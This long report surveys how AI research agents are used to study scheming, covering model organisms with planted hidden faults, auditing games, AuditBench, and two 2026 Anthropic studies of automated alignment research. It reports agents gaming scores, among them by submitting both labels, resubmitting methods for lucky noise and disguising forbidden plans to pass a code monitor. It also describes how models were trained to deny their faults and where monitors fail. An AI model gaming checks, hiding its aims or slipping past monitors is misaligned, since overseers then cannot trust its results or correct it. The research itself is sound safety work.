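# Automating empirical research on AI scheming with AI research assistants

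## What scheming experiments involve and what could be delegated

In AI safety research, scheming means that an AI model covertly and strategically pursues a goal its developers did not intend, while appearing to behave well. To study it, researchers train models with known hidden faults, test how models act when they have a chance to misbehave, investigate suspicious models, and read long records of what those models wrote and did. Nearly all of this work is done on a computer, and researchers have delegated parts of it to language models since 2022. The newest of these assistants are research agents, language models that plan experiments, write and run the code, and report the results with little human input. If research agents do this work well, the study of scheming could speed up as models improve.

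### Why scheming is hard to study

Definitions of scheming broadly agree but differ in detail. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, a Google DeepMind paper by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, requires that the model pursue its misaligned objective knowingly and covertly. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts any covert and strategic pursuit of a hidden objective. It contrasts this with philosopher Joe Carlsmith's narrower usage, in which a schemer behaves well in training in order to gain power later. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) separates the claims that a model has goals that diverge from human ones, that it has a propensity to pursue them on its own, and that it is capable of doing so. Most experiments address only one of these claims. For example,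 a model that lies after its prompt tells it to win at any cost has mainly shown capability.

Scheming is hard to study mainly because a schemer behaves well when someone is watching. Carlsmith writes in *Empirical work that might shed light on scheming* that researchers would be working with a system that actively interferes with their attempts to understand its motives. They most want to know how the model would act if it had a real opportunity to escape or seize control, but nobody can safely give it one. Fake opportunities work only if the model does not realize they are fake. A model that behaves well in these tests may have no hidden goal, or it may have recognized that it was being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* similarly argues that searching before release for inputs that make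 a model do something very bad is useful, but probably cannot settle whether the model is scheming.

Clear natural cases are also rare. *Understanding when and why agents scheme* (Hopman, Elstner and colleagues) gave models realistic opportunities to preserve themselves, gather resources or guard their goals. Elstner puts the baseline rate of scheming near zero, except for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which schemed 3% of the time in one setting. Prompts designed to encourage agency could produce high rates, but prompts taken from real products rarely did. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) identified 698 incidents, none of them catastrophic, in more than 183,000 transcripts that users posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026. The count includes misbehaviour without concealment, and people post what alarms them, so it shows that the behaviours that make up scheming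 occur in ordinary use, but not how often.

Researchers therefore create model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known fault, such as a hidden goal, much as biologists breed mice with a known disease. *Model organisms of misalignment*, a 2023 post from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued for this method on the grounds that there was hardly any strong empirical evidence of AI systems deceiving their overseers. Training a fault into a model on purpose shows that the fault is possible, which is a much weaker result than finding it after ordinary training, or after training designed to prevent it.

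### One project from hypothesis to conclusion

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Anthropic, March 2025) covers every stage of such research. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 faulty models and had a research agent investigate them. Together, the two projects show fairly well which work people keep and which a model can take over.

Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model, the reward model, imitates human ratings. Training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward models make mistakes, and exploiting these mistakes is a form of reward hacking, which means raising a score without serving its purpose. The 2025 project began by asking whether a model could acquire the general aim of pleasing reward models and hide it, and whether auditors could still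 find it. People chose that question. An agent can search the literature and draft twenty alternatives, but choosing among them is harder to delegate because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, human judgement about where to steer research is itself unreliable and so makes a poor training signal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that high-level planning was still a minimal share of what coding agents wrote for the company's researchers in August 2026.

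To build the model organism, the researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe containing chocolate. They then fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku (trained it further on a smaller, chosen set of data) on model-written documents that presented the errors as real, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. Because the model readily admitted what it was doing, they also trained it never to do so. Models can do most of this work. For AuditBench, a version of Claude produced training conversations by acting out faults such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. An automated pipeline got the resulting models to confess, and another model rewrote the confessions as innocent answers for further training. Sheshadri and colleagues still chose the 14 faults and the training methods.

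Someone then has to test whether the fault took hold. The model under study, or target model, had learned about the five remaining quirks but had never practised exploiting them. It still exploited them, and because the 52 quirks have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly score them highly, the team could be confident about the motive. This was a held-out test, in which success cannot come from practice on the test material. Likewise, an agent developing a method must never have access to the data used for the final scoring.

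Agents can write such tests in bulk. In AuditBench, an automated pipeline generated scenarios to bring out each fault, and a judge model (a language model that scores another model's outputs) rated every response from 0 to 10. *AutoHoney* describes a pipeline that plants honeypots (realistic opportunities to pursue a misaligned goal) in production codebases. A person still has to check for mistakes that a human colleague would not make. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the target model.

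Anthropic tested auditing with an auditing game, a blind exercise in which auditors look for a fault that another team has planted in a model. Four teams received the model without knowing how the other team had trained it, and three found its hidden objective. The fastest needed one researcher and 90 minutes. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. An investigator agent, which audits a target model using chat, data-search or interpretability tools, has since found the same objective in a minority of its attempts.

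Auditing and testing both produce transcripts to read. In 2025 the auditors chatted with the model and catalogued its odd replies, such as a sushi recipe that included chocolate. A judge model can sort thousands of transcripts if someone tells it what to look for, which depends on how scheming is defined. Under the labelling guide in *SchemeArena* (2026), an agent is scheming only if it pursues a long-term goal of self-protection or power and deliberately hides this, for instance by presenting a grab for power as "improving efficiency". A model that secretly favours one country without seeking power would not meet that definition, though it would meet the one used by Bowkis and colleagues. A person has to choose the definition and then read enough transcripts to check whether the judge model applies it sensibly.

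The last step, drawing a conclusion, nearly went wrong. The fastest team had used sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. The team prompted the model with a line about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked at which concepts became active, and used them to find the incriminating training data. At first this looked like a way to extract knowledge that the model was concealing. Later the researchers suspected a simpler explanation and tried an ordinary search of the training data with the same line, which worked equally well. A further comparison partly restored confidence in the tool. Starting from the chocolate omelette, the search returned only recipes, while the autoencoder still pointed to reward models. An agent could run either comparison in response to a one-line request, but the valuable contribution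 was doubting a favourable result and thinking of what to compare.

Even a correct result about a planted fault may not hold for a natural one. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* warns that the faults in model organisms are sometimes very easy to detect or train away, while a real schemer's goal might not be. In the auditing game, a small part of the training data explained all of the model's faults, and Anthropic's researchers say auditors can't count on this in real life.

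### The throughput argument

One reason to delegate this work is that human researchers are the bottleneck, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 study from Anthropic. There are more promising directions than people to pursue them, and time spent on well-specified problems takes researchers away from the vaguer ones that most need human judgement. Agents are easy to copy. Nine of Anthropic's automated alignment researchers (AARs), agents that propose, run and refine alignment experiments, worked a combined 800 hours within five days, for about $22 an hour. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of them could in principle compress months of research into hours.

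Copies also have a scientific advantage. A human auditor who has played an auditing game knows the answer and cannot play it again. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) points out that many agents can start from an identical state, so researchers can measure whether a tool helps on average. Agents also improve without any effort from safety researchers, because a better general model is a better research assistant. OpenAI found that from January to July 2026, agents generally became more successful at the tasks its researchers gave them, at several levels of difficulty.

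The argument tacitly assumes that people can check the agents' results and that checking does not use up the time saved. Suppose a task takes a person *h* hours, instructing an agent and checking its result takes *c* hours, and a fraction *p* of the results is usable. Each usable result then takes an average of *c*/*p* hours of human time, so delegation saves time only if *c*/*p* is less than *h*. Take an eight-hour task that needs two hours of instruction and checking. If half the results are usable, each usable result takes four hours and the researcher's output doubles. If one in five is usable, each takes ten hours, which is longer than doing the task alone.

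This formula does not include the number of agents. A thousand copies of an agent produce a thousand times as much to check, and as long as people do the checking, their hours set the limit. Careless checking lowers *c* and seems to raise the limit, but it lets wrong results through.

Wen and colleagues report that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them. This is encouraging, but their task had an automatic score, which most questions about scheming lack. The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted, such as submitting both possible labels for a test example to see which raised the score. Other evidence suggests that delegation can require more human work. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.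 One of Anthropic's 2025 auditing agents found most of the faults planted in its test models, but only by producing many suspicious transcripts that a person then had to review.

Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to grow because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice, and a large volume of output pressures reviewers to hurry. They do not measure how many errors reviewers miss. The example project suggests that *c* differs greatly between steps. Checking that a training script ran takes minutes, but checking an interpretation, like the one about the sparse autoencoder, can mean redoing the thinking, which brings *c* close to *h*.

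### From model-written tests to research agents

AI developers wanted to automate alignment research before any agent could do it. In December 2022 Anthropic published a method for having language models write evaluations of language models, and tested models on more than 150 of these evaluations. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team that aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years, using 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured to date. In AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team's co-leader explained that the automated researcher would then work out how to align superintelligence. OpenAI disbanded the team, by then about 25 people, in May 2024. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), half a dozen sources said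 that the team never received anything close to the promised share and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more. Work on the idea continued after the team was disbanded, and Leike is an author of Anthropic's AAR study. In July 2025 Anthropic presented its first auditing agents: one to investigate a model in depth, one to build behavioural tests and one to hold hundreds of probing conversations in parallel.

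### Three levels of delegation

Research can be automated at roughly three levels. In assistance, a person runs the project, uses a model for pieces of it, such as a script or a batch of test questions, and inspects each piece before using it. In supervised delegation, a person sets the question and the standard of success, an agent carries out a whole stage or project, and the person judges the result and decides what to do next. In full handover, agents also choose the questions and weigh the evidence, while people at most review the final judgement and allocate resources.

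The model-written evaluations of 2022 were an example of assistance. Current research agents mostly work under supervised delegation. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a follow-up to the AAR study, agents searched the literature, proposed methods, trained models and tested them, but people had already chosen the ten failures to work on, the measures of success and the rules.

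Mechanical work is hard to separate from work that needs judgement. Bowkis and colleagues observe that even automated red-teaming, which seems mechanical, involves many small judgement calls about which behaviours to look for, how to construct the environment, and how to interpret what the target model did. A supervisor who reads only the agent's summary leaves all of these decisions to the agent.

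Full handover is the last stage of the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine. Each generation of agents, at first working with human researchers, would produce an overall safety assessment of the next, which uses all the evidence to judge how likely the new model is not to be scheming. If the assessment is good enough, the new model joins the workforce and helps to assess its own successor. People would eventually oversee the work by reading reports, as a funding body does with its grants. They must establish that the first agent is not a schemer, without relying on its own word, because a schemer could sabotage the assessments that follow.

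## Choosing tasks: what agents achieve when results can be scored

Research agents have done best on tasks where a program can score the result. Anthropic ran two large experiments of this kind in 2026. In April, its agents worked on an open problem about supervising strong AI models and far outscored two human researchers. In August, its agents trained small language models to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior. Neither experiment studied scheming, but both are good evidence of what agents can do when success is measured by a score, and of what people have to do to keep that score meaningful.

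### Gradable and fuzzy tasks

An outcome-gradable task is one that a program can score, so an agent can try an idea, see the score and try again hundreds of times without waiting for a person. Wen and colleagues note that most alignment research is not outcome-gradable. Much of it consists of fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. Even if no agent is scheming, research on these tasks could look convincing but contain a critical error that nobody notices, leaving developers confident in a misaligned model.

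Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that tasks where the aim is to make a number go up are the easiest to evaluate, ordinary empirical science is harder, and conceptual research is hardest. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, expects general progress in AI to make agents good at designing and running alignment experiments, but he excludes the design of benchmarks and metrics from this forecast. He groups that design work, which is often the hardest part of an empirical project, with conceptual research, where there is no verifiable signal of progress.

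Most steps of a scheming project have a part that a program can score and a part that it can't:

| Step | What a program can score | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Very little | Whether the answer would change anyone's view of the risk |
| Building a model organism | Whether the model shows the planted fault on prompts it never trained on | Whether the fault resembles one that could arise naturally |
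| Writing tests | Whether a faulty model and a normal one get different results | Whether the test measures scheming or something easier |
| Auditing a model | Whether the auditor names a fault that someone planted | Whether a model with no known fault has a hidden one |
| Reading transcripts | How often a judge model agrees with human labels | Which behaviour should count as scheming |
| Drawing a conclusion | Whether the result repeats on new data | What else could explain it |

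Auditing is the clearest example of how researchers make a fuzzy task gradable. Nobody can score an auditor's verdict on an ordinary model, because nobody knows whether the model has a hidden goal. If another team has planted a goal, that team can score the answer. The auditing agent then becomes good at finding planted goals, which is useful only to the extent that natural goals are similar.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

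For the April study, Wen and colleagues chose weak-to-strong supervision, a problem whose results can be scored. A small model (the teacher) labels training data, often wrongly, and a larger model (the student) learns from those labels. The aim is for the student to perform as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Researchers study this because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, which would put them in the teacher's position.

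The score is called the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy the same large model reaches after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that gets 64.6% right has recovered 4.6 of the 20 missing points, so its PGR is 0.23. The PGR would be 0.97 for a student at 79.4% and 0 for one that only matched its teacher.

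The accuracies in this example are invented, but 0.23 and 0.97 are the study's actual results. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees. This excludes the researchers' own work on the datasets, which they describe as substantial.

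The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies is better. The teacher had about half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the student had four billion. Both were small enough that a training run took less than two hours. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment without the correct labels, and sent its predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR. The agents shared findings and code through a forum.

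Agents made much more progress when people gave each one a vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without one, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, though Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that their PGR was still almost triple the human baseline. More detailed guidance made results worse. Agents with a fixed workflow rushed from plan to full-scale training, while agents without one would first run a small experiment to see whether the idea had merit. Giving agents a large pool of specific ideas, which Claude wrote in advance, also led to much worse results.

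Some of the successful methods were simple. One scored 0.68 by training the student first on the half of the data where the teacher was most confident, then on all of it. A more elaborate method scored 0.93. It searched the student's internal activity for a pattern that seemed to track which reply was better, and gave more weight to training examples where this pattern agreed with the teacher. It then adjusted the student so that swapping the two replies did not change its verdict. Wen and colleagues had expected several of the successful directions to fail.

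The comparison with the two researchers is biased in the agents' favor. The researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents had 800 hours to invent new ones. The agents could also request as many scores as they liked, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge in effect turned the test set into a validation set, meaning data for choosing among methods. The method that scores highest after hundreds of noisy measurements probably owes some of its score to luck.

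Trials on other data are therefore more informative than the 0.97. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to judging solutions to maths and coding problems, changing only the settings. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths and made results worse on coding. This second method relied heavily on what the student could already do without training, and the student was much weaker at judging code.

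The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it had scored 0.78, well below the best. They suspect that they failed to draw out what Sonnet 4 knew, since they only asked it to answer A or B and never let it reason first. Nobody has shown that the agents' ideas work at scale, though one quick attempt with one method isn't enough to conclude that they fail. Anthropic concludes that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

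### How the agents cheated

Some of those peculiarities had nothing to do with weak-to-strong supervision. On the maths task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it had the student choose that answer and ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which groups of solutions were more often correct. They also wrote tests and ran the code to see whether it worked.

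Agents used other tricks to exploit the scoring. They trained many copies of a model with different random seeds (arbitrary numbers that determine chance events in training), kept the copy with the best score, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. They also submitted both possible labels for the five test examples they were least sure about, to find out which label was correct.

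Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it caught, but preventing cheating was harder. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was around ten for hundreds of hours of research, which was too strict to use. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and still cheated. Wen and colleagues eventually used only the chat data for the main search because it was harder to exploit, and kept maths and coding for the transfer trials.

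Running code to find out whether it works, though normally sensible, counts as cheating here because the experiment stands in for a future problem where no such check exists. The score does not reflect that purpose. The shortcuts also kept working on test data that the researchers had chosen to be unfamiliar, such as harder coding problems. A held-out test catches a shortcut only if the shortcut does not work on the held-out data, so Wen and colleagues recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

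### Repairing ten known faults

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a more practical job in their August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, trained open models of two to seven billion parameters to stop misbehaving in specific ways. Chen and colleagues chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure. The agents tried between 150 and 220 methods for most failures, and the study covers 1,601 methods in all.

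A run began with four agents surveying the research literature. Five other agents then worked on the same failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a method, trained the target model for about half an hour on one GPU, received a score and posted the result for the others to read. The score came from three to five benchmarks, and another benchmark was hidden from the agents as a held-out test.

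For every benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated what they call the closed fraction:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before training, and the optimum is a perfect score. A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half of the gap to 100%. The formula has the same form as PGR, but a perfect score is a stricter standard than the ceiling in the April study, which a real model had achieved.

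The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of the closed fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Closed fractions of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 multiply to 0.04, whose cube root is about 0.34, close to their ordinary average of 0.37. But if one benchmark shows no improvement, or gets worse, the overall score is zero however well the method does on the others. The jailbreak benchmarks, for example, disguise harmful requests in three different ways, and a method had to help against all of them. Using several benchmarks mattered because methods that agents developed against only one did not generalise.

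The agents raised the score for all ten failures, but by very different amounts, as Chen and colleagues report:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
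| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
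| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The target models and benchmarks differed, so these percentages can't be used to rank the failures by difficulty. The percentages are also the best results from long searches, so luck has pushed them up a little.

The held-out benchmarks suggest that most of the improvement was not due to luck. For every failure, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on the benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues used these results to choose which method to test further, so they needed another independent test. For this they used Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke misbehaviour and a judge model scores the conversation. The chosen methods reduced misbehaviour for almost every failure and conversation length. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents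 had trained.

This generalisation has a limit that matters for scheming. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose held-out benchmarks that test the same mechanism in new circumstances. For power seeking, the agents worked with one set of text-based adventure games, and the held-out test used others from the same collection. For deception, the researchers treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different faults, and they point out that fixing one need not fix the other. Lying to protect a model's own hidden goal would presumably be a different fault again.

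### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people for ideas. All had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop a method, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. They were paid $150 an hour, while the agents cost about $4 an hour in model fees. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

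The human researchers, however, never saw a score. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison, because they implemented each human idea once as written (with three random seeds), while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly and submit the best of roughly 150. For deception, Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the human proposals closed an average of 20%. But Anthropic adds that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. A fairer comparison would let the researchers test and revise their ideas too.

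A second experiment tested whether agents do better when a person tells them where to start. Thirty runs began from a human's idea and thirty from the agent's own, with similar results. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. In the April study, different starting points helped greatly. The difference may be because those starting points were deliberately vague, while these were specific proposals.

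Every run had access to published research, so the results don't show that human ideas were unnecessary. Of the methods for sycophancy, 98% built on one published technique, in which the target model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a sycophancy run, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. That was a single run and could be chance, but it fits with how the agents worked, mostly refining what people had already found. Research on scheming offers fewer proven techniques to refine, so agents may have a harder time there.

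Chen and colleagues got agents to depart from methods in the literature by accepting only methods that a judge model rated as novel. In the Petri audits, the more original method was much better than the usual one for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

### Safeguards and what got past them

The August study closed several of the April study's loopholes. Agents had been able to extract labels one at a time by submitting predictions. They now submitted a trained model instead, and a separate program tested it on questions they never saw. The operating system blocked access to the held-out data.

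Before training, each agent also had to write a mini-paper describing its method, the reasons for it, related research, the data and the training settings. The system froze the mini-paper before any results came in, so the agent could not later invent a justification for whatever happened to work. The 1,601 mini-papers also let people understand the methods without rerunning them.

A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, then read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data, took training data from the agent itself or another leading model, or had a larger model generate data. Without these rules, an agent could have trained the target model to imitate Claude, which would have improved the scores without revealing much about how to repair a fault. A second monitor compared the code with the mini-paper and rejected methods whose description was wrong or left out something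 important. If an agent edited its code after approval, it had to apply again.

The weakest safeguard was the check on general abilities. Training a model to be safer can make it worse at other things, so every method had to pass tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. A method failed only if its 95% confidence interval (the range of plausible true scores) lay entirely below the untrained model's. Each test had 200 or 300 questions, so these intervals were wide, and a method could score around 11 points lower than the untrained model and still pass.

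Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. No single drop was large enough to fail the check. But if the training had no effect on this ability, it would be unlikely for all ten scores to fall, even allowing for some of the ten having started from the same model. Chen and colleagues write in their appendix that the check "rules out a collapse" but does not certify that abilities are unchanged. Their abstract overstates this result by describing general capability as preserved.

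After each run, another monitor searched the records of the agents' work, including their written reasoning, for cheating. It confirmed attempts in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that noise would raise its score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases agents made training data that copied a benchmark's format while trying to avoid the monitor's attention, and in eight they disguised a forbidden plan to get it approved. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Resubmitting was the only kind of cheating that worked, and although one resubmission reached the top three for the failure it addressed, none became a reported method.

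The 2.4% counts only the cheating that the monitor recognised, which depended partly on the agents writing down what they were doing. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most cases, because Opus 4.8's bad intentions still tend to show in its reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of later models. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The low rate is reassuring about these agents on this task, but much less so about an agent that wants to deceive its monitor.

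### Claude Sonnet 5 trains a stronger model

In most of the August study, a strong model repaired much weaker ones. Developers who want AI to help align its successors need a weaker model to repair a stronger one, so Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker, scoring 156 against 158 on an index of general capability. The early Opus had received some initial alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic gives a model before release.

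Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method. It had to reduce all ten failures together, and the researchers rejected any attempt that made one of them significantly worse. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 training examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and reached an alignment score of 65%. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% on the same audit.

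That is impressive for so little data. Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure, but that procedure has to deal with many more problems than these ten, so the amounts of data aren't directly comparable. The test was also less independent than in the main experiment, where agents worked on public benchmarks and Petri served as an outside check. In this case, Sonnet 5 was working to improve the Petri score itself, and 65% was the best of its attempts.

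In this experiment, the researchers rejected solutions that increased evaluation awareness, a rule that bears directly on scheming. Training a model to do well in simulated scenarios could teach it to recognise them, which would raise its score without improving its behaviour elsewhere. The rule helps only to the extent that researchers can measure this awareness.

### A narrower title

In August the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and Anthropic's announcement of 28 August made the same claim. By November the title was *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The main results are the same in both versions, so new evidence does not seem to have prompted the change.

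The most likely explanation is that the first title was too broad. "Reliably" fairly describes one finding, that agents raised the score for every failure they worked on. It is harder to defend as a claim about alignment failures in general, most of which nobody tested. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that they did not check whether the improvements survive further extensive training on other tasks. The new title matches the narrower conclusion they had already drawn in the August abstract, that automating research on "well-characterized failures" may be practical in the near term.

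### Why a good score does not rule out scheming

In both studies, the agents improved something that researchers could already measure. They were not asked to determine whether any model was scheming, and they did not do so. The safeguards, which were hidden benchmarks, frozen mini-papers and code monitors, all guard against cheating by the research agent. In a similar experiment on scheming, a scheming target model could also cheat by behaving honestly whenever it recognised a test, and the safeguards were not designed for that.

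Suppose an agent finds a training method that lowers a model's rate of lying on a deception benchmark from 40% to 5%. If the model is small and lies whenever it comes under pressure, the method probably made it more honest. If the model has a hidden goal and can recognise tests, it may have become more honest, or it may have learned which situations call for honesty. The score would be 5% either way, and testing another thousand methods on the same benchmark would not show which explanation is right.

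Cotton-Barratt suggests that people may be better at reasoning about which kinds of training produce aligned systems than at measuring how aligned the results are. If so, optimising for the best available metric could produce a worse system than following a well-reasoned plan. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, an account of such runs at Arcadia Impact, reports that metrics often fail to capture the intent of an alignment task.

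Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations. For scheming, this means designing a test that the target model mistakes for a real opportunity to scheme. Chen and colleagues propose automating part of this work with a system that takes a few examples of a newly discovered failure and builds a realistic scenario that the target model has trouble recognising as a test. Someone would still have to find the first examples, and clear natural examples of scheming are rare.

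An agent could search for a better lie detector or a better auditing procedure. Researchers would plant hidden goals in a set of models, score each of the agent's attempts on some of them, and keep several back for a final test. Because the researchers planted the goals, they would know the right answers and could give the agent a score to improve. How much the winning method reveals about a real schemer would depend on how realistic the planted goals are.

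## Building model organisms

Planting a hidden fault in a model takes five steps: specifying the fault, generating training data, fine-tuning the model, training it not to confess, and checking that the fault is present and nothing else has broken. AuditBench is a good worked example because Sheshadri and colleagues published their prompts and recorded which language model did which job. Language models wrote and graded nearly all the text, while people designed the faults, the training and the checks.

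### Specifying the fault

AuditBench's 14 faults range from obvious to well hidden. One model always flatters the user, and another becomes far peppier as a conversation goes on. Others misbehave only in certain situations. One gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally, and another inserts coded messages about AI welfare into its output when it believes it is producing synthetic data.

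Few of these faults amount to scheming as Bowkis and colleagues define it. The model that secretly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions comes close, but the peppy model isn't pursuing any objective. AuditBench therefore mostly tests whether auditors can find hidden behaviour. An auditor would probably need that skill to find a schemer, but it might not be enough.

All the main models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, and all play the same fictional assistant, PRISM-4 from Nexus Research. Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods to plant each of the 14 faults and two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2). They varied the methods because how a model acquires a fault can affect how easy the fault is to find.

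### Demonstrations and documents

Transcript distillation teaches a model the fault through example conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented 3,000 scenarios for each fault, including borderline ones in which the fault should not appear. It then wrote an opening message and a plan for each conversation, and played the user. A version of Claude Sonnet without the usual training to refuse harmful requests played PRISM-4, with instructions to display the fault and deny having it. The researchers added 3,000 conversations on everyday topics so that the finished model would behave normally in other situations, for a total of 6,000 transcripts per fault. They then fine-tuned Llama to produce the assistant's side of these transcripts.

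Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model on descriptions of the fault rather than demonstrations of it. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a fictional story about researchers who discover the fault in PRISM-4, along with about ten key facts about how the fault appears. For each fault, Claude 3.5 Haiku expanded this material into 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations of PRISM-4. After training on these documents, Llama displayed the fault when a prompt told it that it was PRISM-4. Anthropic's 2025 study of hidden objectives used the same technique.

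### Training the model not to confess

Many of the models admitted their faults when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in March 2026 that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for models trained on transcripts. The difference makes sense, since the documents described the fault in words the models could repeat.

To stop this, the researchers first collected confessions from Claude, again playing PRISM-4. Another copy of Claude tried to extract the secret by asking directly, setting up role-play, or prefilling the reply (writing its opening words so that the model has to continue from them). A judge model scored how much of the secret each reply revealed, and a language model rewrote the revealing replies as innocent answers.

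Half of the 56 models then learned to imitate the innocent answers. The other half also learned to avoid the original confessions, through Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which trains on both good and bad examples. KTO worked better, cutting confessions to about 2% for models trained on documents and 1% for those trained on transcripts. Both kinds of training included 1,000 demonstrations of the fault, so that the models would keep the fault while learning to hide it.

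Automation worked less well for writing prefills. Claude's were too weak to force a confession, so the researchers supplied a list of stronger ones. The table shows how they divided the rest of the work.

| Step | What language models did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Specify the fault | Wrote the fictional story and key facts | Which 14 faults to plant, and how to describe them |
| Generate data | Invented scenarios, played both sides of the conversations, wrote the documents | The prompts, the amount of data, and the mix of faulty and ordinary conversations |
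| Fine-tune | No reported role | The base model, the training methods and the settings |
| Train against confession | Tried to extract the secret, scored the replies, rewrote confessions | What score counted as a confession, and which prefills to supply |
| Check the result | Wrote test scenarios, scored replies, searched transcripts for odd behaviour | What to test, and which side effects were acceptable |

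### Checking for the fault and for damage

When Sheshadri and colleagues tested every model in 50 generated scenarios, all 56 displayed their fault more strongly than the original Llama did.

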